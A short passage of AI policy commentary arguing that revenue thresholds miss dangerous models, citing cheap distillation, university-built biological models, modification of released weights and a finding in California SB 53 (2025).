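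A company's revenue also doesn't show how dangerous its models are. A start-up could distil a capable model for a few million dollars, and universities build most of the specialised biological models. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, people the law doesn't cover can modify the model. The state legislature acknowledged this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that the state may then need another law.
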